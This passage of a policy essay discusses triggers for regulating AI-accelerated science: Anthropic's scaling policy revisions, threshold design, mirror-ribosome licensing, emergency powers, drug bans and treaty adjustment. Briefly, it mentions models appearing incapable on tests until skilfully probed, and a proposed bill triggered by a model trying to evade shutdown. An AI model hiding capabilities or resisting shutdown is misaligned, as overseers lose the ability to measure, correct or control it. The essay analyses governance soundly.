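Nobody can directly test whether a model has reached the tripwire, because the experiment would involve making the weapon. Of the substitutes Karnofsky described, laboratory trials with harmless organisms come closest, but they are slow and expensive. Written questions about biology are quick but much easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably safe, while one that passes may or may not be dangerous. He therefore recommended starting safeguards when tests suggest the tripwire is near.

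Part of the appeal was that people could support the same commitment even if they disagreed about when the danger would arrive, since it would require little more than testing if the capability never appeared. Karnofsky saw voluntary commitments as experiments that would later need support from regulation and outside auditors. He also suggested that early versions could include an escape clause letting a company stop complying if a competitor without such safeguards was close to overtaking it.

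Anthropic published the first policy of this type in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards called ASL-3, which include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges) and better security against theft. It did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, although it had not shown that its model was dangerous.

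Over the next nine months, Anthropic could not establish that the risk was high either, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity" when it revised its policy in February (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests, and an extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. In terms of the formula above, measurement had become slower than AI progress, because more powerful models are available before such trials finish.

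The revision dropped the commitment to pause development and release if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved some stronger ones, such as protecting models from theft by hostile governments, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

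*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is Karnofsky's own account of the rewrite, which he led after joining Anthropic. He thinks the old policy made many departments cooperate more on blocking dangerous requests than they otherwise would have. The next thresholds had a worse effect. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well reach them within two years, and the old policy seemed to require defences against state-backed thieves by then. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build those defences in time without pausing development or coming close to it. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could have been extremely damaging to the company, with little visible public benefit. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

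Karnofsky was defending a change he had pushed for, but his admission about pressure reflects badly on his employer, so it is probably reliable. It suggests that an extremely burdensome response can distort the measurement, because the people measuring dread the result.

### Whether if-then commitments failed

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if-then commitments had failed. He said that no company or country had really signed up to them, that the few that came close had regretted it, and that there were no clear tests to serve as the "if". He concluded that campaigners should press for rules that apply immediately, such as liability for harm caused by AI or a moratorium on new data centres.

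Karnofsky replied that attempts to slow AI down directly had achieved even less. Companies now test for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards to match, and laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Habryka considered the EU's AI Act a poor example because its requirements apply to developers from the start, rather than only once a model reaches a dangerous capability.

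Habryka is right that a duty to publish a framework is much weaker than a rule that restricts a company once its model fails a test. Governments have hardly tried such restrictions. But the safeguards of May 2025 came into force before anyone had proved that the models were dangerous, and an ordinary rule would probably not have applied until then. The trial suggests that a voluntary trigger can bring in a response that a company can bear, but it gives little reason to expect a company to stop work while its competitors carry on.

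Williams and Freund reacted badly to the revision at first but then became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything. However, they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think honesty about this is better than a commitment that nobody would follow. They would have liked Anthropic to promise more where this would demand little of it, for instance by requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability.

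### Who measures and who can move the threshold

| Part | Thames flood plan | US ozone rules | Anthropic's policy, 2023 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Sea level, barrier closures and others | Three-year ozone average | Tests of what models can do |
| Measurer | Environment Agency | State and local monitors, under EPA rules | Mainly Anthropic |
| Threshold | Water levels and closures a year | 70 parts per billion by a deadline | Ability to help with weapons |
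| Decision-maker | The agency and its partners | EPA | Anthropic |
| Response | Planned building works | Measures already adopted | Stronger safeguards, or a pause |
| Way to relax it | Later deadlines if the sea rises more slowly | Controls move into reserve | Escape clause, or a new policy |

Anthropic took the measurements, judged the results, paid for the response and could rewrite the policy. One critic in the same discussion objected that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. Outside review helps only if it is routine, but the new policy requires it for risk reports only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will in the meantime be "grading its own homework".

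Small changes to a threshold can matter as much as a dropped promise. Anthropic's old policy had one threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. The new policy keeps only the higher one, which Anthropic had already defined as compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In 2023 the policy's escape clause applied only in an extreme emergency, but in the next version it applied if any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 revision also removed radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. All of these changes were public, but readers had to compare several versions to notice them.

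Some thresholds need to change. The Thames planners lowered their limit on barrier closures, and the American limit on computer exports would have become absurd if officials had never raised it. But somebody might raise a threshold just because the indicator is about to reach it. A law could require six months' notice and published reasons before anyone makes a threshold less strict, and give the decision to someone who does not pay for the response.

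Companies can also avoid a trigger by gaming the test. Karnofsky warned that people who find a rule unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter while ignoring its purpose. AI tests are especially easy to game because a model may seem incapable until a skilled person finds the right way to question it. A company that would rather not find a capability can stop testing early. A model can also seem more capable than it is because it has memorised similar problems. An independent tester has less reason to want either result, but needs full access to the model and enough time with it.

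### Hazards that fall between triggers

Most companies' triggers each deal with one type of hazard, so a combination of hazards can fail to activate any of them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives the example of a cyberattack that weakens the safety procedures of biology laboratories. An AI model that helped with such an attack might stay below the thresholds for both cyberattacks and biological weapons. Other harms may build up gradually, without any one incident serious enough to activate a trigger. Karnofsky had earlier said that if-then commitments suit a few discrete catastrophes better than such gradual harms.

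Mengesha proposes a public registry to find such gaps. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The registry's staff could then notice, for example, that two agencies each expected the other to shut down a laboratory network. Organisations could also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

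Mengesha points to experiments in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avert a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold lay, even though they understood the stakes. Anthropic reported a similar problem when its uncertainty about biological risk left it with a weak case for industry-wide action. A registry would let organisations see one another's plans, but it would not clarify the threshold, and it would cover only scenarios that somebody had imagined. For other scenarios, a government could add a general trigger that lets two independent assessors impose a short hold on further work if both think a result could cause irreversible harm.

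### A signal that acceleration has begun

If research as a whole sped up, many hazards would come closer at once, and a government might want one trigger to bring several prepared rules into force. One proposal is to agree in advance to treat rapid acceleration as having begun once AI has automated half the labour in machine-learning research. That field is sensible to watch because progress there produces better AI for every other field.

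The point at which AI contributes half of all research effort would come fairly early in the acceleration, because total effort would only have doubled. With the exponent of 0.75 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, progress would be about 1.7 times as fast, whereas a tenfold speed-up takes about 21.5 times the original effort. If AI effort then grew 25-fold a year, in line with their estimate, getting from the first level to the second would take about 11 months. That would be enough time to activate a prepared rule but nowhere near enough to pass a new one.

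It is much harder to say when AI has done half the work. By October 2026, AI accounted for more than half of Google DeepMind's lines of production code, but only about 12% of changes were made without human help. Companies also hold the data, and the first to reach half might prefer not to tell its competitors or a regulator.

Anthropic's new threshold, based on how much progress occurs in a year, avoids the problem of dividing up the work. But nobody can confirm a year of doubled progress until much of that year has passed. The flood planners' distinction between a signal and a trigger would help. Auditors could estimate AI's share of research tasks every three months, using one published method for all companies. A share of half would be the signal to staff agencies and rehearse procedures, and a measured rise in the pace of research would be the trigger that brings the more expensive rules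 into force.

### A completed specification

A ban on creating mirror bacteria should not wait for a trigger, since the first success could be impossible to undo. A trigger suits research on the mirror ribosome better, because that work has medical uses and becomes worrying only as it nears completion. The ribosome of the gut bacterium *E. coli* has 54 proteins, so the number chemists have made in mirror form is a convenient measure of progress.

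Suppose this number could double every six months at the fastest plausible pace. Licensing takes six months to start, and quarterly reporting can add three, so the lead time is nine months and the trigger is 54 ÷ 2^(9/6), or about 19 proteins. If a legislature still had to pass the law and took four years to do it, the lead time would be 57 months and the trigger would be less than a tenth of one protein, so the legislature would already be late. The six-month doubling time is only an assumption, and biochemists would have to replace it with a proper estimate.

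| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To have licensing in force before anyone can assemble a working mirror ribosome |
| Indicator | How many of the 54 proteins any laboratory has made in mirror form |
| Measurer | The national assessment body, using publications and confidential reports that laboratories must file every quarter |
| Early signal | At 10 proteins, the regulator appoints licensing staff and rehearses the procedure |
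| Threshold | 19 proteins, or credible evidence that someone has assembled a working mirror ribosome |
| Decision-maker | Nobody for the count, since publishing it starts the process. Three independent biochemists have 14 days to judge evidence of a working ribosome |
| Response | Nobody may assemble a mirror ribosome without a licence, and sellers of long mirror DNA or RNA must check their buyers. This applies six months after the count reaches 19, or immediately if the biochemists confirm a working ribosome |
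| Exemption | Making single mirror proteins for medicine needs no licence |
| Missing data | If the assessment body publishes no count for two quarters, the licensing rule takes effect as if the count had reached 19 |
| Stand-down | The regulator ends licensing if an independent panel finds that a mirror ribosome would not bring anyone materially closer to a living mirror cell |
| Changes | The assessment body may lower the threshold at once, but needs published reasons and six months' notice to raise it |

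A count of proteins is a crude measure. The last few may be far harder to make than the first, so licensing could start years early and make a handful of laboratories do unnecessary paperwork. A new method might instead produce the whole set within weeks, so the specification also includes an event that brings the rule into force immediately. Neither the count nor the event would catch a laboratory that worked in secret, or one in a country without the rule. A treaty could use the same trigger, but only if rival states agreed on who would do the measuring.

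## Choosing between broad emergency powers and detailed advance rules

A legislature can write the licensing rule for mirror ribosomes in advance because biochemists already know roughly what a mirror ribosome would be. Drafters will know much less about other hazards. For those, a legislature can delegate power, authorising a minister or agency to make binding rules later. The legislature decides now who may act and leaves the content of the rules until people know more.

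Emergency statutes delegate the most. They let a government declare an emergency and then do things that would normally need a new law.

### What each approach gives up

A broad power allows the fastest response to an unfamiliar hazard. In the earlier trigger example, an indicator doubles every four months, so a legislature that needs 24 months to act has to start when the indicator is at 1.6% of the dangerous level. A minister who can act within two months can wait until it reaches 71%, when it should be much clearer whether the hazard is real.

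A detailed rule can work as fast as a broad power, but only if it describes the hazard that arrives. Laboratories can also read it in advance, plan around it, and object while legislators are still considering it. Under a broad power, nobody knows what the minister will order, so most objections come after the order is made.

| | Detailed advance rule | Broad emergency power |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate if the hazard matches, otherwise years | Days or weeks |
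| Fit to unforeseen hazards | Poor | Good |
| Predictability | High | Low |
| Legitimacy | Legislators voted on the content | Legislators voted only on who decides |
| Risk of abuse | Low, though a bad rule can last | High, especially if renewal is easy |

Drafting can change the last two rows a great deal, and Britain and the United States have drafted their emergency statutes very differently.

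### Britain's thirty-day power

Part 2 of Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets ministers make regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. An emergency, such as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. The need must be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. The minister must also declare that the regulations are appropriate, proportionate to the emergency and compatible with human rights. The regulations cannot introduce conscription, ban strikes or create offences that carry more than three months in prison.

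Parliament keeps close control over emergency regulations. According to an article in the Law Society Gazette, the regulations lapse unless both Houses approve them within seven days of receiving them, and the monarch or the Speakers must recall Parliament if it is away. Both Houses can also amend the regulations, which they can rarely do with ordinary regulations. The regulations expire after 30 days, and a minister who wants to continue them has to start the process again.

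The government did not use the act for COVID-19, although the pandemic looked like exactly the kind of emergency it was for. Ministers imposed lockdowns in England under a 1984 public health act and took other powers in the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in four sitting days. The Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus* explains that the government wanted changes to public services that might have to stay in place for some time. Jeff King, a law professor, told a committee of the UK Parliament that renewing such powers every month would have been "untenable". The Coronavirus Act also suspended local elections and provided a legal basis for paying the wages of 11 million people, which King thought Parliament should do itself.

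That explains why the 2004 act could not have covered the whole response, but not why ministers did not use it at all. Another committee of the UK Parliament thought it could have served as a "stop-gap" while members examined the Coronavirus Bill properly. The legislation ministers used instead had much weaker controls. The Coronavirus Act required a government report every two months and a Commons debate every six months (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2020). The lockdown regulations often took effect before Parliament had voted on them.

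Ministers could use looser statutes, so the strict one did not restrain them. A legislature that adds a carefully limited power for biological emergencies should also check which older powers a minister could use instead.

The 2004 act would probably cover a mirror bacterium that had escaped from a laboratory. It is much less clear that the act would cover a plan to make one next year, because that emergency would not be "about to occur" in any ordinary sense.

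### American emergencies that do not end

American law has the opposite weakness. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring an emergency, and other statutes provide the powers. Congress passed the act after a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including one that President Franklin Roosevelt declared over the banks in 1933 (Little, History.com). The statute presidents use most is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets them block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It applies only to threats that are "unusual and extraordinary" and come mainly from abroad.

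An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024, since updated), a report for Congress, reports that presidents had declared 77 emergencies under IEEPA by September 2025 and that 46 were still running. These emergencies often last nearly ten years. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

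Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both chambers. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overrule the executive this way, so Congress can now end an emergency only by passing a resolution that the president can veto. A president can therefore keep an emergency in force with the support of just over a third of one chamber.

Presidents are declaring emergencies more often. They declared about seven per four-year term between 1981 and the start of 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 11 between January 20, 2025 and June 2026.

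One entry on that list is about technology. The law behind American export controls expired in 2001, and President George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep the controls running. Congress didn't pass a replacement until 2018, so for 17 years the controls relied on an emergency power instead of an ordinary law. Presidents have kept renewing the emergency even after the replacement passed.

IEEPA would help stop the export of a dangerous material or cut off a foreign laboratory. It would be little help against a purely American laboratory, because the threat would not come from abroad.

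### What American courts now require

In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country, which no president had done in the act's 48 years. The government argued that the president's power to "regulate" importation allowed the tariffs. The Supreme Court rejected this argument six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on February 20, 2026. The majority noted that IEEPA lists nine kinds of action, such as blocking and prohibiting, and that none of them raises revenue.

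Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an official who claims a power of extraordinary economic or political importance to point to "clear congressional authorization". Chief Justice Roberts wrote that emergency statutes are no exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that this part of his opinion is not binding because only two colleagues joined it. Justice Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case, and the three dissenters thought IEEPA clearly allowed tariffs.

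The ruling took about a year. According to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the government had collected more than $130 billion by then, and it imposed replacement tariffs under a different law within hours of the ruling. That law is much tighter. It caps the tariffs at 15% and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them. So the court limited the president's power, but too slowly to matter much in a fast-moving crisis.

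During the pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned many evictions under a 1944 law that lets it take measures to stop diseases spreading. The Supreme Court blocked the ban in 2021, partly because the law's examples of such measures, including fumigation and destroying infected animals, are very different from a ban on evictions. An agency that tried to use the same law to halt research on mirror ribosomes would face a similar argument.

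Until 2024, American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but it has to do so in the statute's text, and courts will check that the agency stays within that discretion.

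Congress can still delegate powers in advance. In 1991 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a power to ban new drugs temporarily, because Congress had said what the official must find and what procedure to follow. But American regulators can no longer count on finding new powers in old statutes. If Congress wants someone to be able to pause an experiment, it should grant that power before the experiment begins.

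### Temporary bans on new drugs

Temporary drug bans are the best-tested example of a narrow power against a fast-changing hazard. Since 1984 the US attorney general has been able to put a new drug under the strictest controls if necessary "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety", a power that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) exercises in practice. Britain introduced temporary class drug orders in November 2011. A Home Office note published by the NSW Parliament in Australia describes them as a "swift legislative option" that gives expert advisers up to 12 months to consider a permanent ban.

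| | US temporary scheduling | British temporary class order |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Imminent hazard to public safety | People misuse the drug, or are likely to, and this can cause harm |
| Expert input | Notice to the health department | Ministers must consult the drug advisory council, or act on its recommendation |
| Time to act | At least 30 days after notice, often about two months | Often a few weeks, including advice |
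| Duration | Two years, plus one if permanent control is under way | Up to one year |
| Vote by legislature | None | Both Houses, within 40 days |
| Possession for personal use | A crime | Legal, though police can seize the drug |
| Use | Dozens of substances since 2011 | About seven orders from 2012 to 2016 |

Once ministers have the advice, they can act quickly. The *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) (No. 2) Order 2015* took effect ten days after they made it. An order can also cover several drugs at once, as in April 2015, when ministers banned five relatives of a prescription stimulant (UK Government, *'Legal highs' to be banned under temporary power*). They have hardly needed the power since 2016, when Parliament banned the supply of psychoactive substances, defined by their effect.

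The American power lasts longer and has fewer checks. Congress does not vote, and the statute bars courts from reviewing the order directly, although a defendant can still challenge it at a criminal trial. The British version seems better suited to an uncertain hazard because it stops sellers first, while experts are still finding out whether users are in danger, and does not imprison anyone for possessing something that may turn out to be harmless.

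A weakness of both powers is that somebody has to notice each drug. Isotonitazene, a strong synthetic opioid, turned up in American laboratories in 2019. The DEA gave notice in June 2020 and the ban took effect in August, so the legal process took two months but the whole response took about a year. At the rate new drugs appeared in Europe in 2014, two a week, about 17 more would have arrived during those two months.

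### What fentanyl makers did next

The DEA ran into this problem with fentanyl, an opioid that is dangerous in tiny amounts. Chemists made variants by changing a small part of the molecule, such as by adding a fluorine atom, and the DEA banned them one after another. In February 2018 it used its power to impose temporary bans on the whole class of fentanyl variants. The order described five kinds of change to the molecule and covered any substance that differed from fentanyl in one or more of those ways, even if no one had made it yet.

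The GAO reported in 2021 that police encounters with the newly covered variants had fallen by about 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. The American order was probably not the only cause, because China, the source of many of the variants, adopted its own class-wide ban in May 2019.

But the class ban did not reduce deaths. American overdose deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to about 74,000 in 2022. Most involved ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal and increasingly made by traffickers in Mexico. Some chemists also switched to nitazenes, a family of opioids that includes isotonitazene. Their structure is so different from fentanyl's that the fentanyl definition does not cover them. The DEA went back to banning individual compounds, including seven nitazenes in one order in April 2022.

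Banning a whole class of toxic chemicals can stop people from making small changes to a banned molecule, but it gives them a reason to look for a different class. The ban would still be worth having because it removes the easiest options, but a regulator should expect the next hazard to come from just outside the banned class.

The fentanyl order also shows that temporary measures can become permanent. It was due to end in February 2020, but Congress extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after it began. Throughout that time, scientists complained that the controls made it harder to study the banned compounds, some of which might lead to antidotes.

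### Evidence on abuse

Most research on the abuse of emergency powers concerns national states of emergency, in which a government may suspend rights or govern by decree. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) collected 853 declarations from around the world and judged 115, or about 13%, to be unlawful. Autocratic governments broke their constitutions more often than democratic ones.

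The pandemic reversed that pattern. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. They were also more likely in countries with better rule of law and in those whose constitutions gave the government more emergency power. The last result counts against the view that broad powers will keep a government within the law.

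Tighter procedures do not necessarily help either. In the larger dataset, emergencies were more often unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them. A government in a hurry may skip an inconvenient step, much as British ministers avoided the 2004 act. The higher rate may also be partly an artifact of counting, since a constitution with more requirements gives a government more ways to break it.

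Written limits do matter, though. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) concluded in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* that constitutions constrain even governments that came to power in a military coup.

Emergency powers can also weaken democracy itself. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the usual risk were 4% a year, a state of emergency would raise it to 7%. Part of this link may arise because leaders who already want to weaken the opposition have a good reason to declare an emergency.

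There is little sign that broader emergency powers save lives. Across 122 countries hit by natural disasters between 1990 and 2011, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, even after adjusting for how many people each disaster affected. The powers may not have caused the deaths, since badly run states may be more likely to write broad powers into their constitutions. But if such powers were highly effective, we would expect to see some sign of it in the data.

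This evidence counts mainly against giving a government general powers in case a scientific hazard someday requires them. It has little bearing on a power to ban one drug or pause one laboratory, because a minister cannot use a temporary class drug order, for example, to silence a newspaper.

### When nobody has the power

Supporters of emergency powers reply that a government without them will act anyway, but unlawfully. Casey and colleagues recount that American presidents in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often did this openly, risking impeachment and personal lawsuits and leaving Congress to approve or condemn their actions afterwards. In the First World War, President Wilson instead asked for authority beforehand, and by the end of 1917 Congress had passed 22 statutes allowing him to take control of private property. Governments still improvise, and the International Law Association's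 *Human Rights in Times of Emergency* (2025) treats emergencies that states never declare as a separate category.

Denmark provides a recent biological example. In November 2020, a mutated coronavirus was spreading from farmed mink to people, and officials feared it might make the vaccines then in development less effective. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced that farmers had to kill every mink in the country, more than 15 million animals. But the law allowed the government to order this only on infected farms and in zones around them. The agriculture minister resigned two weeks later. Parliament did not authorize the wider cull until December, when most of the mink were already dead.

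The reply is right that frightened governments will not wait for a statute. But Denmark needed only the specific power to cull healthy animals outside an infected zone, not an unlimited power, and somebody preparing for animal diseases could have thought of that in 2015. The choice is harder when nobody could have guessed the right measure in advance. In those cases, a general power that lapses within weeks is probably better than open illegality.

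### Designs in between

A government can often foresee what it will need to do even if it cannot foresee the hazard. Whatever escapes from a laboratory, officials will probably want to stop work there, secure the samples, find the people exposed and prevent anyone else from buying the ingredients. Four design features make use of this predictability.

Officials can draft regulations and consult on them before an emergency, leaving blanks for the organism or chemical. King told the UK Parliament that parts of the Coronavirus Act came from drafts prepared after Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for a flu pandemic. This saved time, but the drafts reflected the pandemic that officials expected. The act contained no specific lockdown power, so ministers had to use powers in the 1984 act.

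Officials had also prepared those drafts without consulting Parliament. A House of Lords committee asked them to consult it in future, but in its *Government response to the Lords Constitution Committee's report on COVID-19*, the UK Government promised only to "always endeavour" to provide opportunities for scrutiny. The United States has done worse. Since the 1950s, its executive branch has kept emergency orders ready for a president to sign and kept them secret, so nobody outside can point out mistakes. Some secrecy is reasonable for a plan to catch terrorists, but laboratories would have to follow a containment order, and their staff are the people most likely to notice that a clause won't work.

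*Listing the permitted actions.* The tariff ruling shows that courts take a list seriously. A power for biological emergencies might allow a regulator to pause an experiment, seal a laboratory, require records, take custody of samples and stop sales of named materials. It would not mention elections, the press or taxes, so a government could not use it for those. A short list may omit an action that turns out to be necessary, as Danish law did. Drafters can reduce that risk by testing the list against past outbreaks and accidents and keeping a general emergency statute as a last resort.

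One option is to make emergency powers expire quickly and require larger majorities to renew them. Most constitutions cover how an emergency starts in much more detail than how it must end, according to an essay from Temple University. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that a legislature should approve an emergency by an ordinary majority at first, then by 60% after two months, 70% after four and 80% after that. South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A state of emergency lasts 21 days, the first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly, and any later one needs 60%.

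This reverses the American arrangement, in which ending an emergency is harder than continuing it. The drawback is that under Ackerman's final rule, just over a fifth of the members could end a measure that is still keeping an organism contained. Legislators can prevent this by passing an ordinary law before that rule applies, which takes only a simple majority. If the government cannot find a majority for that law after six months, it probably should not be using emergency powers either.

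A laboratory that loses money whenever it reports a worrying result has a reason not to report, so governments could compensate laboratories for the pauses they order. When bird flu reaches a British farm, the government pays for the healthy birds it kills but not for those already sick or dead, so the farmer gains by reporting early. Paying a laboratory $2 million for a 60-day pause, for example, would be cheap if it led to one early report of a dangerous organism. The expense would also discourage officials from ordering pauses casually. Laboratories that broke the rules or hid the result should get nothing, since otherwise they would have less reason to be careful.

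### Emergency powers over AI systems

Several proposals from 2026 would give governments emergency powers over AI itself. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported in July on a bipartisan bill that would let the US Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. Events that could trigger this power include a model trying to evade a shutdown, an incident that kills at least ten people, and economic damage of at least $100 million, according to an article reposted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors.

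The bill uses some of the designs above. It lists graduated responses, from slowing a model to shutting it down completely, and requires companies to build in advance the means to carry them out. A company that ignored a shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, or $600 million a month. That might not deter one of the largest companies if it thought its model was worth more.

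According to TechRound, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment in May, backed by 11 MPs, that would let ministers turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has also argued that British officials lack the powers they would need in an AI-enabled disaster. In a report described by TIME, it proposes letting them compel technology companies to share information and restrict public access to models.

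These powers would help while somebody was still using a model to design a weapon, but would do little once a laboratory had the design, because shutting down the model would not delete the laboratory's copy. A threshold of ten deaths would also be reached too late for an organism that spreads by itself. For hazards from AI-accelerated science, a government also needs powers over the laboratories and suppliers that turn a design into a physical object.

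### Which power to use

The table is for governments that have some idea of what they may face. If a case fits more than one row, the higher row is usually better because legislators have settled more of the content in advance.

| Situation | What to prepare | Example | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can describe the act now, and it could do irreversible harm | A ban in force now | Making a mirror bacterium | A power to amend the definition |
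| People can describe the act, but it is not yet dangerous | A contingent rule with a trigger | Assembling a mirror ribosome | An independent measurer and a way to stand down |
| The type of hazard is known, but new versions keep appearing | Temporary bans on named versions or a class | New toxic chemicals | One-year limit, expert advice and a vote |
| The hazard is unknown, but the response is foreseeable | A power limited to listed actions, with regulations already drafted | An unfamiliar organism escapes from a laboratory | Short expiry, a rising vote and compensation |
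| Neither the hazard nor the response is foreseeable | A general emergency statute | A kind of accident nobody has imagined | Approval within seven days and lapse after 30 |
| An emergency has lasted about six months | An ordinary law | Long-term controls on a material | Full debate and a simple majority |

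## Negotiating conditional agreements between states

A government can use the powers above to pause a laboratory at home, but to pause one abroad it needs an agreement with other states, preferably one that can take effect later without further negotiation.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

The case for agreeing to share gains before anyone knows who will win rests on John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people would choose fairer rules if they did not know their place in society. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, the United States and China are racing to build AI far more capable than people. Before either wins, they could agree that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits.

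A guaranteed 20% share and a 20% chance of everything give a state the same share on average. The guarantee is better only for a risk-averse state, one that gains less from each additional percentage point than from the one before. Suppose the value of a share to such a state is the share's square root. A guaranteed 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2 × √1, or 0.2. A guaranteed share of only 4% would be as good as the gamble, because √0.04 is also 0.2.

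By the same formula, a rival with an 80% chance of winning would accept any guaranteed share above 0.8², or 64%. The two minimums add up to 68%, which leaves 32% to bargain over. That margin shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the rival would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
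| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Overconfidence can prevent a deal. If both states think they have an 80% chance of winning, each wants at least 64% of the total, and no division satisfies both. With this formula, talks fail whenever both states put their own chances above about 71%. A government may also care mainly about being stronger than its rival, and a guaranteed 20% would leave it weaker. MacAskill and Moorhouse's best reply is that cooperation could make the total so much larger that a smaller share would be worth more than winning the race.

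### Why the winner would comply

One objection is that the winner no longer has any reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and say that making such promises credible is very challenging. They hope AI will help, for instance with technology that enforces treaties, but that technology might arrive only after someone has won.

The veil-of-ignorance argument explains why states might sign an agreement early much better than it explains why they would comply later. It seems safer to hand over part of the gains early, so that the losing side already holds something valuable when the result becomes clear. For example, states could share ownership of factories or keep copies of essential equipment in several countries. They could also agree on what counts as cheating. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if seizing space resources clearly broke international law, other countries would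 be more likely to intervene while they still could. Neither measure would restrain a state that gained an overwhelming lead within weeks.

Compliance is less of a problem when states have nothing to gain from breaking an agreement. Nobody gains from making mirror bacteria, so states would mainly need a way to act quickly when the science changes. Three existing agreements have procedures for this.

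### Tightening the Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although scientists did not yet know how large a cut was necessary. They also agreed on a way to change the cuts later. Panels of scientists and engineers review the evidence at least every four years. Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*, the parties can then adjust the limits if they receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting. They must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds vote.

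An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after official notice, according to the treaty text quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. Originally, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of all consumption, so the largest users could block a change. A 1990 amendment agreed in London, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced this consumption requirement with separate majorities of developing countries and of the other parties.

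UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from seven meetings, the first in 1990 and the latest in 2018. The first adjustments replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records that the parties adopted them on June 29, 1990, and that they entered into force just over eight months later, on March 7, 1991. The parties have always reached consensus, although the prospect of losing a vote may have helped them reach it. A state that rejects an adjustment can opt out only by leaving the protocol.

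The procedure covers only chemicals that the protocol already lists. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted the London Amendment, which added several chemicals, on the same day as the first adjustments, but it entered into force 17 months after they did. Covering only listed hazards is a serious limitation for AI-accelerated science, where the next hazard may not be on any list. Governments also found it easier to tighten the limits because companies were developing substitutes for CFCs.

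### Adding novichoks to the chemical weapons lists

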